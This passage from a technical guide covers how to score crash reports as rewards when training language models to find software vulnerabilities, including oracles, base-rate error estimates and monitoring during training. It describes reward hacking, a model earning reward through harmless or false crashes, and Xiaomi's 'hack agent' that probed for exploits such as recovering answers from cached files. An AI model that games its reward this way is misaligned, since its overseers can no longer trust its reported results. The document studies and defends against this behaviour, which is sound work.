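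DARPA's final had a similar structure. A team earned points for each distinct vulnerability, and DARPA multiplied its score on each challenge by

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. At *r* = 0.9 the multiplier is almost exactly 1, at 0.5 it is 0.94, and at 0.1 it is 0.34. This is a lenient penalty, but according to the *SoK* analysis it cost the team Theori 16.3 points and dropped it from second place to third.

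The multiplier penalised crashes that the organisers couldn't reproduce, faulty patches and other wrong answers, but a reproducible, harmless crash in the project counted as accurate. An audit task meant to discourage noise has to count such crashes as errors.

The scorer also has to decide when two inputs show the same bug. One finalist's system produced more than 1,200 inputs for a single planted vulnerability before it ran out of resources. Duplicates counted as inaccurate submissions in the semifinal, but in the final they earned no extra points and carried no accuracy penalty.

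Grouping inputs by stack trace is quick but unreliable. lkmidas says the team tried both the organisers' stack matching and a language model, and each merged bugs with different causes. The team returned to a cautious comparison of crash site and report type for its inputs, and used repairs to identify duplicate patches. If the repair for each of two bugs also stopped the other's inputs, the system treated them as one bug.

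For a training task with known bugs, the task author can prepare builds in advance that identify the bug behind most crashes. One build has every known bug repaired, and each of the others has all but one repaired. If an input crashes the build that still has the row overflow but not the fully repaired one, it triggers the row overflow. If it crashes the fully repaired build, the crash is either noise or a new bug. Four known bugs require five builds, plus extra copies for any sanitizer that can't share a build with the others.

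Both measures are complicated by vulnerabilities in real programs that nobody has listed. A scorer that treats these finds as errors will lower the precision of the best rollouts. DARPA avoided this by settling the list after the round, when it could combine the planted bugs with those the teams had found. Rewards are needed sooner during training, so the scorer can instead leave a crash of the fully repaired build out of both measures until an engineer has looked at it, and reject it automatically if it matches known noise.

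The semifinal also encouraged variety with a multiplier that grew with the number of different weakness classes a team discovered or patched. With seven possible classes, discovering one raised the multiplier from 1 to about 1.17, and discovering all seven raised it to 1.5. A training task that copied this would need a carefully chosen list of classes, because if memory leaks were on it, a single leak would earn the same bonus as a first use-after-free.

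### The six inputs under each rule

The table assumes leak detection is on, undefined-behaviour warnings are fatal, and each input runs on the build that reports it. Input B uses the careful palette code and input E uses the display version, so only A is a vulnerability. The two tests that rely on a record use A's overflow as the recorded bug. The type list accepts overflows, uses of freed memory and uninitialised values. The severity scale gives 1 for an out-of-bounds write, 0.5 for an out-of-bounds read or an uninitialised value, and 0.1 for anything else. The audit column assumes an engineer has already identified the harmless crashes.

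| Input | Any reproducible crash | Type list | Differential test | Reference match | Severity scale | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, heap overflow write | reward | reward | reward | reward | 1 | raises recall |
| B, debug assertion | reward | none | none | none | 0.1 | lowers precision |
| C, leak on an error path | reward | none | none | none | 0.1 | lowers precision |
| D, false MemorySanitizer report | reward | reward | none | none | 0.5 | lowers precision |
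| E, signed overflow | reward | none | none | none | 0.1 | lowers precision |
| F, harness bug | reward, unless someone reviews the harness | none | none | none | 0.1 | lowers precision |

The differential test and the reference match look perfect here because the record is good. They do worse on the serious versions of the same bugs. The careless palette code, the truncated picture and the allocation version of input E are real vulnerabilities, but both tests reject them as long as the record describes the row overflow. The type list also rejects the palette and allocation bugs, because the program stops at the assertion or the fatal warning before AddressSanitizer can report anything. It accepts the truncated picture, but for the wrong reason, since the report is identical to the false one for input D. Only the preparation described for each report type (rebuilding without assertions, instrumenting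 the libraries and making warnings non-fatal) separates the serious versions from the harmless ones.

### Recommended defaults

The right default depends on whether the model is looking for any bug or reproducing a known one. "Drop" in the last column means removing the task from the training set.

| Report | Open discovery | Reproducing a known bug |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow or use of freed memory | full, once per distinct bug, if the harness is sound | full if the type and top project frame match |
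| Null dereference at a small, fixed offset | none, unless an outsider can stop a shared service | drop, with the same exception |
| Failed debug assertion | score what the program does when rebuilt without assertions | use the rebuilt program's error as the reference, or drop |
| Stack-protector or heap-consistency abort | rerun under AddressSanitizer and score that report | use the AddressSanitizer report as the reference |
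| Release check, panic or uncaught exception | full if an outsider can stop a shared service, otherwise usually none | match the message and location under the same condition, or drop |
| Memory leak | none, with leak detection off | drop, or use the repeated-request test for a service |
| Uninitialised value | full if it reaches the output, an address or a size; partial if it only affects a branch | match, if the reference report survives the dependency rebuild |
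| Signed overflow, bad shift and similar | none alone; full for a memory error that follows | use the memory error as the reference, or drop |
| Write outside an array of known length | full, if valid sample files don't trigger the check | match the check and the source location |
| Timeout or memory exhaustion | none, unless the task describes a service and sets limits | drop, with the same exception |
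| Fault in the harness | none | drop |

Reproduction tasks can be filtered strictly because there are thousands of them. Dropping a doubtful record loses only one task, whereas keeping it may reward noise every time the task comes up. The reference match is the best main rule for these tasks because it is repeatable, needs no repaired build, and can be described exactly in the model's instructions. The differential test is worth adding where several known bugs share a function.

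Open discovery needs a broader rule, because refusing to reward a report type there affects every program in the training set, and the model may learn to ignore that kind of bug. Reports of uninitialised values therefore stay eligible despite input D. Many of them mark real vulnerabilities, and an engineer can remove the false ones by preparing the build. Leak reports are not eligible, because even a true one usually describes a harmless event, and a separate task can cover the exceptions. Timeouts also need their own task, since sanitizers slow a program down and an input that exceeds the harness's time limit may finish quickly in the released version.

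V8 remains an exception to the treatment of assertions. Elsewhere, any partial reward should stay within the limit derived from the GRPO calculations.

When a program has several confirmed bugs, the audit score is better than a separate reward for each crash because it keeps training from concentrating on the easiest bug. Audits take more work to prepare, so most training sets will probably combine many reproduction tasks with fewer audits. Both can use the same builds. When an engineer confirms a new bug from an audit, its input and report become the reference for a reproduction task, and its repair goes into the next fully repaired build.

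## Testing the rule before training and auditing it during training

The defaults in the last section come from reasoning about each kind of report. How often they are wrong depends on the programs in the training set and on what the model submits, so an engineer has to measure the error rates using a set of crashes that experts have investigated by hand.

### Labelling a sample of crashes

1. Run the training tasks with a naive crash oracle, so that the collection includes crashes the proposed rule would refuse. Use the model that will go into training, at least one stronger model and a fuzzer. The fuzzer hits shallow bugs over and over, while a model that reads the code reaches different ones.
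2. Save each input with its build and complete output, and record the proposed rule's verdict.
3. Group the crashes by report type and verdict, and draw a random sample from each group. Rare types need extra places in the sample, or there will be too few to judge.
4. Give each sampled crash to two security engineers who know how the program is deployed but not what the rule decided. They run the checks for that report type, starting with the harness, and label the crash as security-relevant, real but harmless, a fault in the harness or build, or undecided. A third engineer settles disagreements.
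5. Scale each group back up to its full size. For each report type, calculate the share of harmless crashes that the rule accepts and the share of security-relevant crashes that it refuses.

The labelled counts must be scaled to the size of each group to estimate the false-reject rate, which is the share of security-relevant crashes that the rule refuses. Suppose the rule accepts 1,000 of 10,000 crashes, and the engineers label 100 accepted and 100 refused crashes. They find 60 security-relevant crashes in the accepted sample and 3 in the refused sample. Scaled up, that is 600 accepted and 270 refused, so the rule refuses about 31% of the security-relevant crashes. This estimate is very rough, because 3 in 100 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, which puts the false-reject rate between 9% and 56%. Most of the labelling effort should therefore go to the refused crashes.

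Checking a small sample of verdicts can miss many errors. In *CKGFuzzer* (2024), a language model writes harnesses and another step judges the crashes. That step classified 168 of 199 unique crashes as caused by harnesses that misused the library. The researchers checked a random 10% of those verdicts by hand, about 17 crashes, and agreed with all of them. If 25 of the 168 verdicts had been wrong, a sample of that size would still have contained no errors about 6% of the time.

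Expert labels can be wrong too. *FuzzAgent* (2026), which describes another harness-writing system, reports that 108 suspected bugs passed the researchers' validation, but they dropped six after hearing from the libraries' maintainers. It is worth sending maintainers some of the crashes that the engineers found hardest to label.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose that 5% of a model's crashes are security-relevant, and that the rule accepts 95% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 2,000 crashes:

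| | Security-relevant | Not security-relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| Accepted | 95 | 190 | 285 |

Only 95 of the 285 accepted crashes, or one in three, are real vulnerabilities. The rule looks accurate on each kind of crash, but it is applied to 19 times as many harmless crashes as real vulnerabilities. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI systems that search for vulnerabilities, and recommends making the model supply evidence that ordinary code can check.

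If a share *π* of crashes is security-relevant, and the rule accepts a share *s* of those and a share *f* of the others, then

share of accepted crashes that are real = *πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

For nine in ten accepted crashes to be real, with *π* and *s* as above, *f* can be at most 0.56%, which means the rule accepts no more than one harmless crash in 180. If experts label *n* harmless crashes and the rule accepts none of them, *f* is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so they would need to label about 540 harmless crashes to confirm a rate that low.

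Removing harmless crashes before they reach the rule often takes less work. Suppose turning off leak detection and preparing the builds removed 1,500 of the 1,900 harmless crashes. If the rule still accepted 10% of the remaining 400, it would accept 40 harmless crashes and 95 real ones, so 70% of accepted crashes would be real.

### Why the measured rate gets worse

The 10% in this example is an average over the harmless crashes the model submitted before training. Suppose the rule always refuses 1,710 of them and always accepts the other 190, which are false MemorySanitizer reports caused by one uninstrumented library. Training discourages the kinds of crash that the rule refuses and reinforces the kind it accepts. Once the model stops submitting the refused kinds, the rule accepts every harmless crash that remains, so its false-accept rate has risen from 10% to 100% even though the rule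 hasn't changed.

Training can also find gaps that the sample missed. If one crash in 2,000 exploits a gap, a random sample of 500 will probably contain no example. A run with 1,000 cybersecurity rollouts per step, about the size of Xiaomi's, would reward the exploit every second step on average, and each reward would make it more common.

Developers can find such gaps early by having a model search for them. Xiaomi did this for its coding tasks with a "hack agent" that tried to earn reward without doing the work. Xiaomi gave the agent examples of exploits from earlier experiments, such as recovering a solution from cached files, and asked it to look for new ones too. It found many that the company hadn't seen in training. Engineers kept blocking the exploits and rerunning the agent until it could no longer find one in any environment.

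The same method should work for crash rewards. An engineer can show a model the complete reward rule and ask for inputs that earn reward without revealing a vulnerability. Valid compressed pictures and forged sanitizer reports are good starting examples. The engineer then adds each successful input to a permanent set of tests for the rule. The set also includes the project's valid sample files, which must earn nothing, and the reference input, which must earn reward every time.

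### What OSS-Fuzz's records show about base rates

*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) sorts 23,907 bugs from 316 projects by type. The bugs date from 2016 to 2020, and the table gives the main groups.

| Fault types | Share of bugs | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, memory exhaustion, null dereference, stack overflow, leak, abort | 52% | the program stops or slows down |
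| Integer overflow, assertion failure, bad shift, division by zero | 23% | unintended program logic |
| Buffer overflow read, uninitialised value, use-after-free read | 14% | exposure of memory contents |
| Buffer overflow write | 2% | corruption of memory |

These figures count distinct bugs, but a training run rewards each rollout separately, so how often each bug turns up also matters. ClusterFuzz labels a bug a fuzz blocker if the fuzzer hits it too often to test the code beyond it. Leaks were the most common type among the 1,773 blockers, at 15%, followed by assertion failures at 14%. Buffer overflow reads came third at 12%, so a frequent crash isn't necessarily noise.

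*What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) covers 44,102 OSS-Fuzz issues and reports that OSS-Fuzz had marked 21% of the bugs as security-related. With that base rate, the rule in the example would be right about 72% of the time. But ClusterFuzz bases the mark on the crash type, so the mark repeats the mistakes of a type list and can't replace expert labels.

The time developers take to fix a bug is no better as a label. After excluding bugs that were hard to reproduce or blocked the fuzzer, Ding and Le Goues found that developers fixed leaks in a median of 2.3 days and buffer overflow writes in 2.8 days. Leaks are probably just easier to fix.

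A report recorded as fixed may still have been false. Developers are supposed to mark false reports as "won't fix", but Keller and colleagues note that developers don't always do so. If the code later changes and the report stops appearing, OSS-Fuzz records a fix. The study found some cases like this, though they didn't seem widespread. A training set built from these records could include false reports as real vulnerabilities.

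### False accepts from model-written harnesses

Training environments need many harnesses, and a language model can write them cheaply. Several studies suggest that bugs in these harnesses cause most of the crashes they produce, as with input F.

The largest of these covers OSS-Fuzz-Gen, Google's system for writing harnesses with language models. In *FalseCrashReducer*, Amusuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran it on 1,555 functions from 336 projects, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even after they gave the model a list of each function's requirements, the harnesses produced 4,835 crashes, and an analysis agent classed 70% of them as false. A second agent then checked whether the remaining crashes could happen when the program started from its normal entry points. It rejected 57% to 65% of them, depending on the set of functions. If both agents were always right, about 12% of the crashes would be real.

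The researchers reviewed 20 of the second agent's analyses and found that only 10 reached reliable conclusions. They also ran the agent three times on each of 200 crashes, and it gave the same verdict all three times for 68% of them. The 70% figure has a similar weakness because it also comes from a language model. The system also targets functions deep inside a program, which rely on earlier code to check their arguments, so harnesses that call only a library's public functions should do better.

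In one case, a harness passed a one-byte buffer to `flexbuffers::GetRoot`, which reads the last two bytes of its input. AddressSanitizer correctly reported a heap-buffer-overflow, which any list of accepted crash types would include. The agent rejected the crash because the project's own tool, `flatc`, first verifies that the buffer has at least three bytes. That check prevents the crash in `flatc`, but another program that uses the library might skip it. An expert could reasonably accept or reject this crash unless the task names the deployed program.

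Other systems show the same problem. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports 15 real bugs and 43 false crashes, some of which were assertions that failed after a harness called internal functions in the wrong state. *FuzzAgent* reports false-positive rates of 94% to over 99% for three earlier systems, and 20% for its own after automatic filtering. In 12 of the 20 mistakes that the researchers caught themselves, the filtering agent had missed the library's documented rules for calling the function.

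*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) reports contacting the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about model-written harnesses. The main concern was trust, because earlier automated tools had sent many reports with convincing sanitizer traces that came from faulty harnesses. An expert who labels crashes from the trace alone will make the same mistake as the rule and count harness faults as real bugs.

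### Serious bugs behind minor reports

Measuring false rejects is harder because nobody investigates most of the crashes that a rule rejects. The CVE list, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, gives some indirect evidence. Ding and Le Goues found 98 OSS-Fuzz bugs with CVE entries. A rule that accepted only double frees and dangerous reads and writes would have rejected 16 of them, including one leak, one assertion failure and one abort. These numbers can't give an error rate, because people rarely request CVE entries for OSS-Fuzz bugs, and when they do, it is mostly for memory corruption.

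Two studies searched for worse effects of Linux kernel bugs whose reports looked minor. Both used bugs from syzbot, Google's continuous fuzzing service for the kernel. *SyzScope* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2022) examined more than a thousand bugs that seemed low-risk. It continued past the first error and used fuzzing and program analysis to look for other outcomes. It found high-risk effects for 183 of the bugs, more than 15%, including writes to addresses an attacker could choose.

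In *GREBE*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) varied how the kernel reached each bug, because the same mistake can cause a harmless-looking warning on one path and memory corruption on another. For 26 of the 60 bugs they tested, they found errors that suggested a greater potential for exploitation.

Neither percentage transfers directly to a library like the image parser, because the kernel often continues after a warning and the bugs came from a fuzzer rather than a model. But the results show that the first report is weak evidence that a bug is harmless.

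An engineer can adapt the method to check a reward rule. For a sample of crashes that the rule refused, the engineer runs a fuzzer from each input for an hour, on a build with AddressSanitizer and without debug assertions. If the fuzzer finds a memory error, an expert decides whether the original crash has the same cause. A clean result doesn't prove that the crash was harmless, so this check gives a lower limit on the false-reject rate.

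### Label errors in CyberGym

The records behind a task can be wrong even if the rule works as intended. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, describes several kinds of "failed detections" in CyberGym that weren't clearly the model's fault. Some came from limits of the harness, and others from mismatched sanitizer reports or crash traces. In other cases the input triggered a different bug, or the description, the repair and the reference disagreed. depthfirst gives no counts, but argues these errors make the difference between scores of 90% and 95% hard to interpret. Xiaomi corrected what it considered flawed CyberGym environments before scoring its own models.

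Other label errors favour the model, such as the 89 inputs in Ding and Wu's analysis that triggered the wrong bug but passed the differential test. Most of these errors probably involve real faults, so they overstate the model's ability to follow a description more than its ability to find bugs.

False rejects matter more as models improve because they make up a larger share of zero rewards. Suppose that bad labels cause every correct input to be rejected on 4% of tasks. A model that can solve 20% of the tasks would fail 80% and be wrongly rejected on another 0.8%, so only about 1% of its zero rewards would be mistakes. A model that can solve 95% would fail 5% and be wrongly rejected on 3.8%, so 43% of its zero rewards would be mistakes. A task on which a strong model never earns a reward is therefore worth checking by hand.

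Xiaomi looks for such errors in its coding tasks by having an agent attempt each task four times. An auditing agent then compares all four solutions with the specification and the rewards. A passing solution that looks wrong suggests a false accept, and a failing one that looks right suggests a false reject. Xiaomi also reruns the tests eight times to find unstable results. For crash tasks, the auditor could check whether the input triggers the described bug. Because the verdicts in *FalseCrashReducer* were unreliable, the auditor should select tasks for an expert to examine and shouldn't change rewards directly.

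### What to monitor during training

The most useful chart shows how much of the reward comes from each report type. Here is an invented example from an open-discovery run:

| Share of rollouts rewarded for | Start | Step 10 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heap overflow | 12% | 15% | 14% |
| Uninitialised value | 3% | 14% | 38% |
| Other accepted reports | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Any accepted report | 20% | 35% | 57% |

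The success rate has nearly tripled, but almost all the improvement comes from one report type. The model may have learned to find a real class of bug, or it may be triggering false reports caused by an uninstrumented library. An engineer should read a few dozen of the new reports before the next long stretch of training.

A second measure is how concentrated the rewards are in a few top project frames. If frame *i* receives a share *pᵢ* of the rewarded crashes in a project, the effective number of frames is 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …). Ten equally common frames give 10. If one of the ten receives 91% and the others 1% each, the result is about 1.2. A sharp fall can mean that the model keeps triggering the same harmless check, or that it keeps triggering the same easy real vulnerability. In reproduction tasks the reference determines the frame, so this measure is mainly useful for open discovery.

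Every few steps, a script should also rerun about 100 randomly chosen rewarded inputs on a build with the release version's flags and AddressSanitizer. A plain release build is a poor test because a program can often survive a small overflow. Uninitialised-value reports need a binary rebuilt with MemorySanitizer, or Memcheck, instead. If 95 of the 100 inputs still cause an error at the start of training but only 60 do later, the model has probably found something that exists only in the reward build.

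The last check is a held-out set of programs with known vulnerabilities that experts have graded for severity. These programs should share no harnesses, and as few libraries as possible, with the training tasks, so that tricks learned in training don't carry over. At regular checkpoints, the model searches them, and experts or carefully prepared builds confirm what it finds. If the training reward rises while the number of severe vulnerabilities it finds stays flat, the extra reward is probably noise. With 200 vulnerabilities and a success rate near 30%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so small changes mean little.

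All these checks require the environment to keep each submitted input, the build, the full report and the version of the rule that scored it. Most inputs are small, so storage is rarely a problem.

### What Xiaomi's audits cover

Xiaomi continued to look for reward hacking during training by regularly auditing saved rollouts, and it used what it found to improve the environments. For most of its coding tasks, a grading model also compared the rollouts in each group that had both passes and failures. If the grader confirmed that a solution depended on a leaked or outside answer, it reset the reward to zero, and the training system recalculated the group's advantages. Xiaomi reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout training for both of its models.

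This figure is encouraging for code repair, but it provides almost no information about crash rewards. The grader worked only on coding tasks, and a harmless crash involves no leaked answer for it to confirm. Even if the grader had covered the cybersecurity tasks, the overall figure could hide a serious problem there. Those tasks made up 4% of the mix, so half of their rollouts could have earned reward for noise while adding only 2 percentage points to the total. The figure is also a lower limit, because it counts only confirmed hacks and leaves out any that the grader missed.

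Xiaomi's cybersecurity rule may well have had few false accepts, because it required the report type and location to match a reference. Checking that would take a separate audit of rewarded crashes, broken down by report type.

### When noise turns up mid-run

When an audit finds noise, the first step is to remove the affected tasks from the run so that they stop reinforcing it. The repair depends on the cause. False MemorySanitizer reports and leaks require a new build. If the build is sound but the rule accepts a harmless event, such as a null dereference at a small offset, the engineer should change the rule. If the reference report is wrong, the engineer should correct it or drop the task.

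The first repair may not be enough. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a harness that added spaces to the end of a YAML file and asserted that its meaning stayed the same. The assertion failed 141 times, but the harness was wrong, because trailing spaces can change the meaning of some YAML text. After ChatGPT corrected the harness, the researchers fuzzed it for three hours, and the same assertion failed 162 times on inputs with a different pattern. After any repair, an engineer should therefore let the hack agent try again and rerun the labelled crashes, partly to check whether the repaired rule now rejects real vulnerabilities.

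In asynchronous training, the corrected rule can still rescore rollouts that are queued for the model to learn from. The system then has to recalculate the advantages for the whole group, because no longer rewarding noise also raises the advantage of each real find. Relabelling rollouts that the model has already learned from can't undo the update, but it shows when the noise began to spread.

That date helps in deciding whether to continue from the current model or return to an earlier checkpoint. Continuing works if most groups still contain some real finds, because the noise then gets a negative advantage and gradually disappears. It doesn't work for groups where every rollout submits the same harmless crash, because those rollouts all score zero under the corrected rule.

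In the earlier training calculation with three outcomes, about 12% of groups of 16 would contain no overflow at the start, and about 45% would contain none by the time 99% of rollouts earned reward. At that point, going back to a checkpoint from before the noise spread probably takes less work than training the habit away.
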